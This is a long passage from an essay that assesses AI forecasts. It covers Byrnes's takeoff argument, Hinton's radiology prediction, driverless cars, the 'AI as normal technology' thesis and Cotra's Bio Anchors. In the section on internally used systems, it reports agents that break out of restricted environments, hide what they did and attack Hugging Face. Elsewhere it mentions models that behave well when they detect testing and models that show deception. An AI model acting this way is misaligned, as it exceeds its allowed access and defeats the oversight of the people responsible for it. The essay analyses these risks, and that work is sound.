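Another defence of the old picture is that it was early. In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff), whose subtitle borrows Yudkowsky's phrase about the basement. Byrnes expects a still undiscovered learning algorithm, something like the one the human cortex uses, rather than a return to hand-written minds.

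Byrnes starts from the fact that people invented language, science and industry with no more advanced species to copy. Language models get most of their ability by imitating what people have already written, and he expects them to level off before they become superhuman. A system that learned as the cortex does would not have that limit, and it would need frighteningly little computing power to train. At Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion operations a second for the brain, twenty years of human experience comes to roughly 6 × 10²² operations, a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

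Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff because of competition with language models. An algorithm that learns without imitating people will look useless for a long time, because language models will do everything better. Once it can do anything that matters, he thinks, it will need very little further research to reach superintelligence. A small group could therefore go from obscurity to a decisive lead without its AI rewriting itself. If he is right, there are still reasons to expect a sudden, local takeoff, but they differ from the original ones, which the failure of Yudkowsky's paradigm removed.

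Byrnes answers several objections, including that someone would have found such an algorithm by now. He replies that every discovery is missing until somebody makes it, and that researchers are still looking. Another objection is that language models will match such an algorithm before anyone finds it, or will find it themselves, in which case the breakthrough would happen inside the large companies. This objection has become harder to dismiss since he wrote, because in 2026 nearly every group of forecasters turned out to have underestimated language models, and models that do a growing share of AI research are well placed to find the algorithm that replaces them.

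The estimate of computing power is also doubtful. A child starts with a brain that evolution has been shaping for hundreds of millions of years, and the first working copy of the brain's learning method would probably be far less efficient than the original. Deep learning spent decades as a promising idea before developers had the chips and engineering skill to make it useful. If a new method began to work, companies with enormous computing resources would copy it as soon as they heard of it, so a small team would keep its lead only if it kept the secret or needed very little time.

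Byrnes has at least made a prediction that could be proved wrong before any takeoff. If language models keep improving until they can do everything the best human researchers do, including inventing new fields, he will have lost his main reason for expecting the basement scenario.

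## Radiologists and driverless cars: forecasts of fast replacement

Yudkowsky expected the wrong kind of AI, but forecasters who expected the right kind have also missed. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field ignored them, and by 2016 their success had vindicated him. That year he predicted that they would soon outperform radiologists, while Tesla and Ford were promising cars that would drive themselves. All of these forecasts were too early, partly because the systems lacked abilities that the forecasters took for granted. The usual explanation, deployment friction, also accounts for part of the delay. Friction is whatever delays the use of a system that already works, such as regulation, liability, cost and habit.

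### Hinton's advice

Hinton told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "just completely obvious" AI would outperform them within five years. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, quotes both remarks. According to a paraphrase in the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, he said deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would do better because it could get much more experience than a doctor. He added that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. Fortune (2026) reports that he also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but "hasn't yet looked down". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, writes that nobody on stage objected.

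Even the ten-year deadline passed in the autumn of 2026, and American hospitals cannot find enough radiologists. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, 2025 saw a record 1,208 training places, record vacancy rates, and average pay of $520,000, which was 48% more than in 2015, or about 10% more after inflation. An economist told Fortune that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which uses AI heavily, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

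The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. But Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those who had started using or testing it reported a high degree of success.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* summarises the interview). The "just off on timing" defence from Tetlock's list only partly fits, because Hinton changed more than the date of his forecast. In 2016 he expected AI to do better than radiologists, and he now expects radiologists and AI to read most images together.

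His other defence, that he meant only images, is more plausible. In 2017, a year after he spoke, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But a forecast about images alone did not justify the advice to stop training radiologists, which is why Gans separates the two. The advice also assumes that reading images is most of the job, that hospitals will trust the software, and that the number of scans won't grow much. Even at 1,000 training places a year, somewhat below the 2025 figure, five years without trainees would have added 5,000 to the country's shortage of radiologists.

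### Why radiologists still have jobs

A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking whether patients needed a scan. If AI took over all the reading and the other work stayed proportional to the number of scans, a hospital would need 64% as many radiologists for the same number of scans.

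But the number of scans might not stay the same. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, which made radiologists much faster and cut the wait for results by at least half. Doctors responded by ordering more scans. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. If AI increased scans by the same proportion, a hospital would need 0.64 × 1.6 = 1.02 times its original staff.

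This result depends heavily on the 36%. A reader objected in a comment on Mousa's article that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read images. For a group that spends 80% of its time reading, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32, so about two-thirds of the jobs would disappear. In either case, the forecast missed because Hinton misjudged what the job involves and how much work there would be, not because of friction or a fault in the software.

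Other evidence suggests that the models lack some of the abilities the job requires. A model can be up to 20 percentage points less accurate at a hospital whose images it wasn't trained on, because hospitals use different scanners and record data differently. Developers often don't discover this before approval. Of the models with a reported number of test sites in 2024, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. Developers also tend to train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which are the cases doctors already find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Most of these models do one task on one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Newer general-purpose models may remove that limit.

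Regulation and insurance also slow replacement. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor, and developers who retrain an approved model need a new approval. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. Many insurers therefore cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, and one sells policies with a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace a great many radiologists. The AuntMinnie opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and disagrees.

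Hospitals adopt software quickly when there is little friction, as when somebody pays them to use it and a doctor still signs the report. In 1998 the FDA approved an early kind of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 extra for each mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. This experience gave hospitals some reason for their later caution about AI.

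Friction and ability are also hard to separate because rules and insurance depend on reliability. The FDA sets a high standard for software that works alone because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, has met that standard. It is used only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and it refers them to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Its maker also promises to pay for damage from wrong results if the clinic follows the instructions. When a developer is confident enough to accept liability, much of the friction disappears. But the radiologist Curtis Langlotz, quoted by Knowable Magazine, points out that software can be more reliable than a doctor on average and still make mistakes that no doctor would. This makes it hard for a developer to justify that confidence for radiology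 as a whole.

Hinton's warnings about AI, which he still stood by in 2025, share an assumption with his radiology forecast, that software can surpass people by learning from far more experience. In 2016 he thought it would beat doctors because it could learn from so many more cases. He now fears digital minds partly because many copies of a system can pool what each has learned. In radiology, what software learned at one hospital turned out to be less useful at the next than he expected. This is slight evidence against the assumption, and the success of language models trained on much of what people have written is stronger evidence for it. The miss casts more doubt on how well he judges his own certainty. He had called the radiology forecast completely obvious, which is a reason to be cautious about accepting his probability of catastrophe on trust.

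### Cars that drive themselves

Forecasts of driverless cars were often more specific than Hinton's.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016: cars without steering wheels or pedals will carry passengers in a ride-hailing service in 2021. | Ford closed Argo AI, the developer it had backed, in 2022. |
| Elon Musk, October 2016: by the end of 2017 a Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls. | Tesla missed the deadline. |
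| Elon Musk, April 2019: Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. |

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, made more progress. It opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and was operating in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from the state regulator's latest figures that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier.

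That is a real business, but a small part of all driving. Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California between July and September, 48% of them with no passenger. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, so Waymo accounted for roughly 0.04% of the total. Waymo has about 4,000 cars. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf relays a report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months.

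The cars still need human help. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would need help about once a week. Collisions, counting even the slightest contact, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable figures.

Freeways have been harder for Waymo, which stopped using them for more than two months in the spring and summer of 2026. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars to correct their software, after its cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026)). Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The cars returned to the freeways at the end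 of July, and the problem came back. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including three outside California (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

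### Friction or missing ability?

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports both the ban and Waymo's claim that its cars crash far less often than human drivers. The two are compatible, because a car can be safer than a person on most roads and worse in a few unusual places. A situation that arises once in a million miles would come up about 33 times in three months of Waymo's driving in California, but somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it once a century. Developers with a few test cars may not learn that such a situation exists. A person who meets it for the first time can usually work out what the cones and flashing lights mean.

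Reliability is also slow to prove. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. Treating each death as a separate crash, a developer would need to log about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars have them no more often than human drivers do. A hundred test cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 50 years to drive that far. So even if the software was good enough early on, developers couldn't have shown it without putting many cars on the road, and regulators had good reason to require proof of safety before allowing that.

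Musk's first promise is an easier case, because friction can hardly explain why Tesla missed the deadline. The drive from Los Angeles to New York required only one car, with no customers and no change in anyone's habits, and a person could legally have sat behind the wheel throughout. Friction doesn't explain the missing million robotaxis very well either. When Musk predicted them, he acknowledged that regulators would not approve them everywhere, but he expected approval somewhere in 2020. Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in Arizona that year, so at least one state would have let a good enough system operate.

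The cars' lack of ability therefore probably accounts for most of the delay up to about 2020. Since then Waymo has had a system that drives well on ordinary streets, and friction explains more of the delay. The company has to buy cars, build depots, hire remote staff and get permission for each new area. A regulator barred its cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones, so that restriction comes at least partly from a lack of ability.

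If friction is the only cause of the delay, a change in the rules could bring replacement within a few years, but if the system lacks a necessary ability, the change would just cause more accidents. Analysts therefore need to check for missing abilities before they attribute a delay to friction.

### Slow adoption as a protection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made cases like these part of a general theory. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and using those products. Each stage has its own speed limits. Factories took about 40 years to get large gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, even if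 methods improve very quickly.

Driverless cars are their main example of a "capability-reliability gap". AlphaZero, a board-game program, became better than any person at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which improved the software again. That loop took more than two decades because developers could not safely let the cars make millions of mistakes on real roads.

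Narayanan and Kapoor extend the theory to danger because they think AI does most of its good and most of its harm when people put it to use, not while developers are building it. If they are right, whatever slows adoption slows the harm as well as the benefit, and gives people time to notice problems. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. They argue that its owners would then switch it off, long before anyone put such a machine in charge of something important. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They leave military AI out of the analysis.

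Waymo's year on the freeways both supports and weakens this argument. The cars failed, outsiders noticed, and the state withdrew permission within months, which is how adoption should work under the theory. But Waymo had earned its freeway access by driving well on millions of city trips, and that record did not show how the cars would behave at a closed ramp. Good behaviour in minor tasks is weaker evidence about major ones if the major ones involve new situations, and weaker still if a system behaves well because it can tell it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct.

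Narayanan and Kapoor also use driverless cars to answer the claim that competition makes developers careless. Waymo was the cautious company and is now ahead. Cruise, which General Motors owned, expanded more aggressively, lost its licence in California and closed. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its driverless unit. This is good evidence that liability and licences can punish carelessness, at least where everyone can see a crash and knows whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the opposite happened with social media, because nobody could easily trace the harm to a particular product. A dangerous shortcut inside an AI laboratory might stay hidden for even longer.

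The theory doesn't depend on slow progress in AI itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who had moved towards their view because of GPT-5 might not have understood it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them.

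The new essay puts less weight on slowness as a defence. It argues that delay can give society valuable time, but that society has to use that time to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. It cites resistance to driverless cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of people protecting the status quo for its own sake. The essay appeared on 10 November, one day before California banned Waymo from its freeways.

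### Systems that nobody has to adopt

The premise that risks arise mainly from deployment is the weakest part of the argument, because AI companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else can buy them. Their staff know how to use the models and don't need approval from a hospital board or malpractice insurer. Adoption is therefore easiest where a fast takeoff would begin, since AI could speed up AI research even if only one company used it.

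Internal use has already caused trouble. In May 2026 METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, published a report on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report lists 44 cases of AI agents knowingly doing things their users didn't want. Some of the agents broke out of restricted environments or hid what they had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack in July, lasting several days, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Slow adoption could not have prevented this attack, because it did not depend on customers using the agents.

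Narayanan and Kapoor can reply, as they have always said, that the main defences against a misbehaving system lie outside it, in better computer security and controls on important decisions. An AI that escapes would find it harder to do damage if people had not yet given it control of the power grid. This is a good reason to keep AI out of such systems, but keeping it out offers little protection against an AI that can break in.

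Kapoor and Narayanan's group also has evidence that AI research is not yet fully automatic. The group asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, but see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and tasks that need judgement. If they are right, this limit on AI's abilities will slow takeoff, however quickly hospitals buy software. But if AI agents learn to do open-ended research next year, slow adoption by hospitals will not hold them back.

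### What slow adoption changes

Slow adoption weakens warnings of sudden mass unemployment more than it weakens other warnings about AI. Radiology looked easy to automate because it had digital images and clear tests, yet ten years later it employs more people. But slow adoption protects some workers more than others. Radiologists have licences, patients and malpractice insurers, and most office workers don't. Machines already make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, by Mousa's figures, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge large job losses among translators and copywriters. Slow adoption makes it less likely that every occupation will change in the same few years, but it offers little assurance about any particular one.

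Slow adoption also makes warnings about dependence on AI look less urgent, because organisations keep staff who can do the work without it. But people can come to depend on AI quickly once their organisation adopts it. In a 2004 trial, breast specialists who read mammograms with software found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group who read the same films without it found 68%. Many of those with the software seem to have assumed that a film was clean if the software didn't flag anything.

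Slow adoption doesn't weaken warnings about misuse, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that their argument about misuse, unlike their argument about jobs, doesn't depend on slow diffusion, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their argument about jobs but thought AI might quickly become dangerous in many fields. Kapoor and Narayanan think society can manage the danger if defenders also use AI and governments invest in resilience.

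Friction may even help attackers. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital has to fund and approve the purchase and train its staff before it can use the same model to look for weaknesses in its own computers. Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

The unreliability of AI has kept radiologists in work and driverless cars off freeways, but it protects people less well against attacks that use AI. A radiology model that fails on one scan in a hundred may be unusable on its own, while an attacker can keep trying after a failure. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the attempts are independent and nobody stops the attacker, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts works is 95%.

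Slow adoption doesn't in itself make alignment easier, but it could give researchers more time and more failures to learn from if the dangerous systems aren't used until customers adopt them. If the companies that built those systems are already running them internally, researchers will have no more time to prepare, even if radiologists keep reading their own scans for another ten years.

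## Cotra's 2020 forecast from computing power

The dates forecast for radiologists and driverless cars were too early, but one of the most careful forecasts of the period seems to have been too late. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report known as "Biological Anchors", which led to a median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. Strictly speaking, the forecast hasn't missed, because nobody has built transformative AI yet, but AI's inputs have grown much faster than Cotra expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), finds that most informed opinion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Because Cotra had published the numbers behind the calculation, other people could work out which ones were wrong.

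### From brains to a date

In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as software that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In numbers, the economy would grow ten times faster and double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Alexander had explained the method in an earlier post, *Biological Anchors*. In outline, Cotra:

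1. estimated how much computation a human brain performs;
2. estimated the computing power needed to train a neural network of that size with the methods of 2020;
3. estimated how quickly better methods would reduce that requirement;
4. estimated how quickly computing power would get cheaper, and how much more developers would spend on it;
5. found the year in which developers could afford the training run.

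Unlike Moravec, Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train a mind, not just to run one. For a network the size of a brain, the estimate was roughly

training computation = operations per second of thought × seconds of thought per example × number of examples.

The number of examples comes from scaling laws, which are measured relations between a model's size, its training data and its performance. The seconds per example, called the horizon length, are how long a system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. This is about one second for predicting the next word, but it could be hours for a task such as mastering a new skill. If the network performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and needs 20 trillion examples, training takes 2 × 10²⁸ operations with a one-second horizon and 2 × 10³² with a horizon of 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

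Nobody knew which horizon was right, so Cotra took a weighted average of several comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. Ahuja and Schmidt count six in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*. Some assumed a brain-sized network with a short, medium or long horizon. The most demanding anchor used all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. Alexander notes that this figure counts only nematode worms, because all other animals together add a negligible amount.

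*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* puts the median requirement at about 10³⁵ operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³, so developers had to increase effective compute by a factor of a trillion. Cotra thought it 80% likely that the methods of 2020 would produce transformative AI if scaled up far enough. That assumption has held up well so far.

In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson published a revised model, summarised in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the work of improving chips and methods, so progress speeds up before AI can do everything. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

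### Where the growth estimate went wrong

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) replaced Davidson's inputs with growth rates that Epoch AI had measured. Alexander used the comparison to check Cotra's numbers as well. Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing power would get cheaper. But they expected better methods to make computing power only 1.3 times as effective each year, while Epoch AI's figure was three times. They also made a smaller mistake by leaving out the growing length of training runs. Alexander calculated that they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold.

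By the earlier formula for waiting times, a trillionfold increase takes 12 / log₁₀ g years, where g is the yearly growth factor. The expected factor of 3.6 was the product of about 2.8 from growth in computing power and 1.3 from better methods, so one can correct each separately.

| Growth in effective compute | Yearly factor | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra expected | 3.6 | 22 |
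| With only computing power corrected | 4.7 | 18 |
| With only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.4 | 13 |
| With both corrected | 10.7 | 12 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about nine of the ten years. Counting from 2020, the corrected date is 2032 and the uncorrected date is 2042. Even the later date is well before Cotra's median, because she expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive.

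Alexander reports that the corrected version of Davidson's model gives about 2030, and treats the higher growth rate as the explanation. Crox's own post shows that the growth rate explains only about half of the change. Crox started from the interactive version of the model, in which effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year and AI could do all economically useful work by 2040. Raising the growth rate to about 12-fold a year moved that date to late 2034.

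The rest of the change came from a lower estimate of the computation required. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that doing all the tasks would take six orders of magnitude more computation than doing 1% of them, so full automation now seemed to need 2 × 10³² operations instead of 10³⁶. With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028, and Crox's central, aggressive and conservative scenarios average about 2030. The aggressive scenario, in which AI automates everything by the end of 2026, won't happen.

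Correcting the measured error in algorithmic progress therefore moves the date to the early or middle 2030s. The last few years of the change come from lowering the requirement, based on a judgement about what AI could do in 2024, which Crox calls the more debatable step. The correction for algorithmic progress does well on the four tests of a diagnosis: Cotra had stated the assumption, other people measured it separately, the correction is large enough to explain most of the difference, and it leads to a new date. The lower requirement has much less evidence behind it.

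### One study of image classifiers

Cotra had warned readers about this number, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown (2020). They measured how much computation later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 program that had greatly improved on earlier image recognition. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less. The requirement had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year.

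Cotra then chose a slower rate, with the computation needed halving every two and a half years, a 1.3-fold improvement a year. She reasoned that image recognition was a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers were trying to improve, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure the computation it took. Such a model might also need progress in several areas at once, such as vision, language and movement. The study's own rate would have shortened the 22 years in the table to 18. The study's low figure also added about five years to the wait.

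Hernandez and Brown had themselves given reasons to expect faster progress. In machine translation they found a 61-fold gain in three years. They also pointed out that their method counted only reductions in the computing power needed to repeat something a network had already done. It left out the progress that had made the achievement possible, which they thought could be worth another factor of 100 or more. A forecast of an AI that nobody has built depends heavily on that kind of progress.

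Alexander blames the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet made the obvious improvements. But the trend rested on only six networks, which may have mattered as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a later study of the same image benchmark in which the computing power needed halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement a year. The study's range, 4 to 25 months, includes the older figure. For language models, a 2024 study of 231 systems found a halving time of 8.4 months (range 4.5 to 14.3). Even the slowest rate in that range, 1.8-fold a year, is well above Cotra's 1.3.

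### Doubts about the threefold figure

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually measure how much AI has improved, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra computing power, and attribute the rest to better methods. The results vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four- to eightfold progress a year, with intervals as wide as one- to tenfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three- to sixtyfold.

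In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions the gains came from. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the computation, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Yet the 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023.

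Most of the difference seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352, and including the other inventions raises it to 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest models had only about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

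A developer could therefore appear to make algorithmic progress every year just by training ever larger transformers, without discovering anything new. The efficiency of such models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* comes to a similar conclusion. It estimates that, apart from the transformer and one correction to how developers balance model size against data, better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018. That is about 30% a year, the same as Cotra's number. But better learning algorithms are only part of what makes training cheaper. The essay gives the example of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat cost $73, about 600 times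 less. The author roughly guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, running the hardware more efficiently 2.5 and better training data 8. Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

Even these lower figures put the date before the 2050s. With computing power growing 3.6-fold a year, a 2.1-fold gain from methods makes the wait 14 years instead of 12, and a 1.9-fold gain also makes it about 14. As long as developers keep enlarging their training runs, the date hardly depends on whether a gain is attributed to the methods or to the scale that makes them useful.

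*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual formula, in which ability depends on computing power multiplied by the quality of the methods, would be misleading if computing power stopped growing. In the extreme alternative it describes, progress stops once better methods need more computing power than anyone has. The paper also offers an explanation that is more hopeful for developers short of chips. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were able to do large runs, and with fewer chips they might have found others.

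### Which critics found the weakness

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's approach. He thought the computing power of brains and evolution was a poor guide to what an AI would need. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find a better approach first, so the true date was earlier. He was right that Cotra's date was too late, but existing methods have improved faster than she expected, and no new paradigm has replaced them.

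*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* gives Yudkowsky more credit. Since 2024, much of developers' progress has come from letting models think longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier model in the series had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The post argues that Yudkowsky predicted this kind of change. A commenter replied that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Long thinking also builds on the same trained networks, which makes it a weak example of a new paradigm.

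The post has a better argument about averaging. Rough guesses can give a good answer when their errors are small and independent. If each of five guesses is off by about a factor of two, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But averaging can't help if none of the guesses is related to the quantity being estimated. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. This shows that the extreme anchors had little effect on the forecast, but not that the remaining anchor was right. Crox cut the requirement 5,000-fold, and Cotra later lowered it too, so Yudkowsky's distrust of that number was reasonable.

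The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Cotra's chip prices were about right, but the forecast of algorithmic progress was weak. Nostalgebraist briefly said that readers should distrust that forecast too, and quoted Cotra's admission about how little research had gone into it. He didn't say whether it was too high or too low.

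Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had two more years of data and expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had assumed. He also objected that she had used single values for this rate and for the fall in chip prices, which made the forecast too confident. A rough calculation supports him. If Cotra had given equal weight to rates of algorithmic progress of 1.3, 1.7 and 3, and left everything else in the table unchanged, a third of the probability would have fallen around 2033. Her model gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Hobbhahn's criticism came closest to the real fault, and Cotra could reasonably have been uncertain about the rate even in 2020.

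A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence* gives a less charitable explanation: an organisation can always get a long report whose conclusion doesn't shock it. Nobody can rule this out, and Cotra's errors did tend to make her forecast date later. But readers found the weakest number through warnings she published herself.

### Cotra's own revisions

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved the median to 2040. She now gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036, as a summary of the post records. In 2020 she had given it only 15% by 2036. Her reasons, roughly in order of importance, included:

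- An AI that automates most AI research would be enough, because it could then help to build systems that automate everything else.
- Such an AI might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so training with short horizons could be sufficient.
- Growing investment, and AI systems that do part of the research, would probably make chips and methods improve faster than she had assumed.
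- Her 2020 estimate of how much computation a dollar buys had been almost ten times too low.

The last error, a factor of ten, equals less than two years of growth at 3.6-fold a year. Cotra argued that future investment and automation would speed up algorithmic progress, and a commenter asked whether she still used the old rate for the present. The error Alexander later identified was in that starting rate.

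Cotra also described the pressures on her judgement. A large revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to change her forecast too slowly. Most of her friends believed in short timelines, which pushed her toward earlier dates. She constantly heard criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early.

Her forecasts for 2026 also somewhat underestimated the pace of progress. Her forecast of time horizons had failed by March. In January she had also made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, giving five about an 80% chance and five about 20%. When she scored them in August, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours and earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they could probably make a simple visual novel. Of the five less likely predictions, which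 included an AI organising a wedding for 100 guests, only writing a publishable mathematics paper had arguably happened.

So AI had done about three of the five likelier tasks and one of the others, with more than four months of the year left. Cotra's probabilities implied four and one by the end of December, so they were about right. She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. But she didn't automatically raise her estimates for more extreme events, partly because she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, and AI tends to do better on those.

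### What the error means for danger

Cotra's report contained no claim about whether alignment is hard, and the numbers that turned out wrong don't bear on that question. Researchers cut the cost of training faster than expected, but that doesn't make a neural network easier or harder to align.

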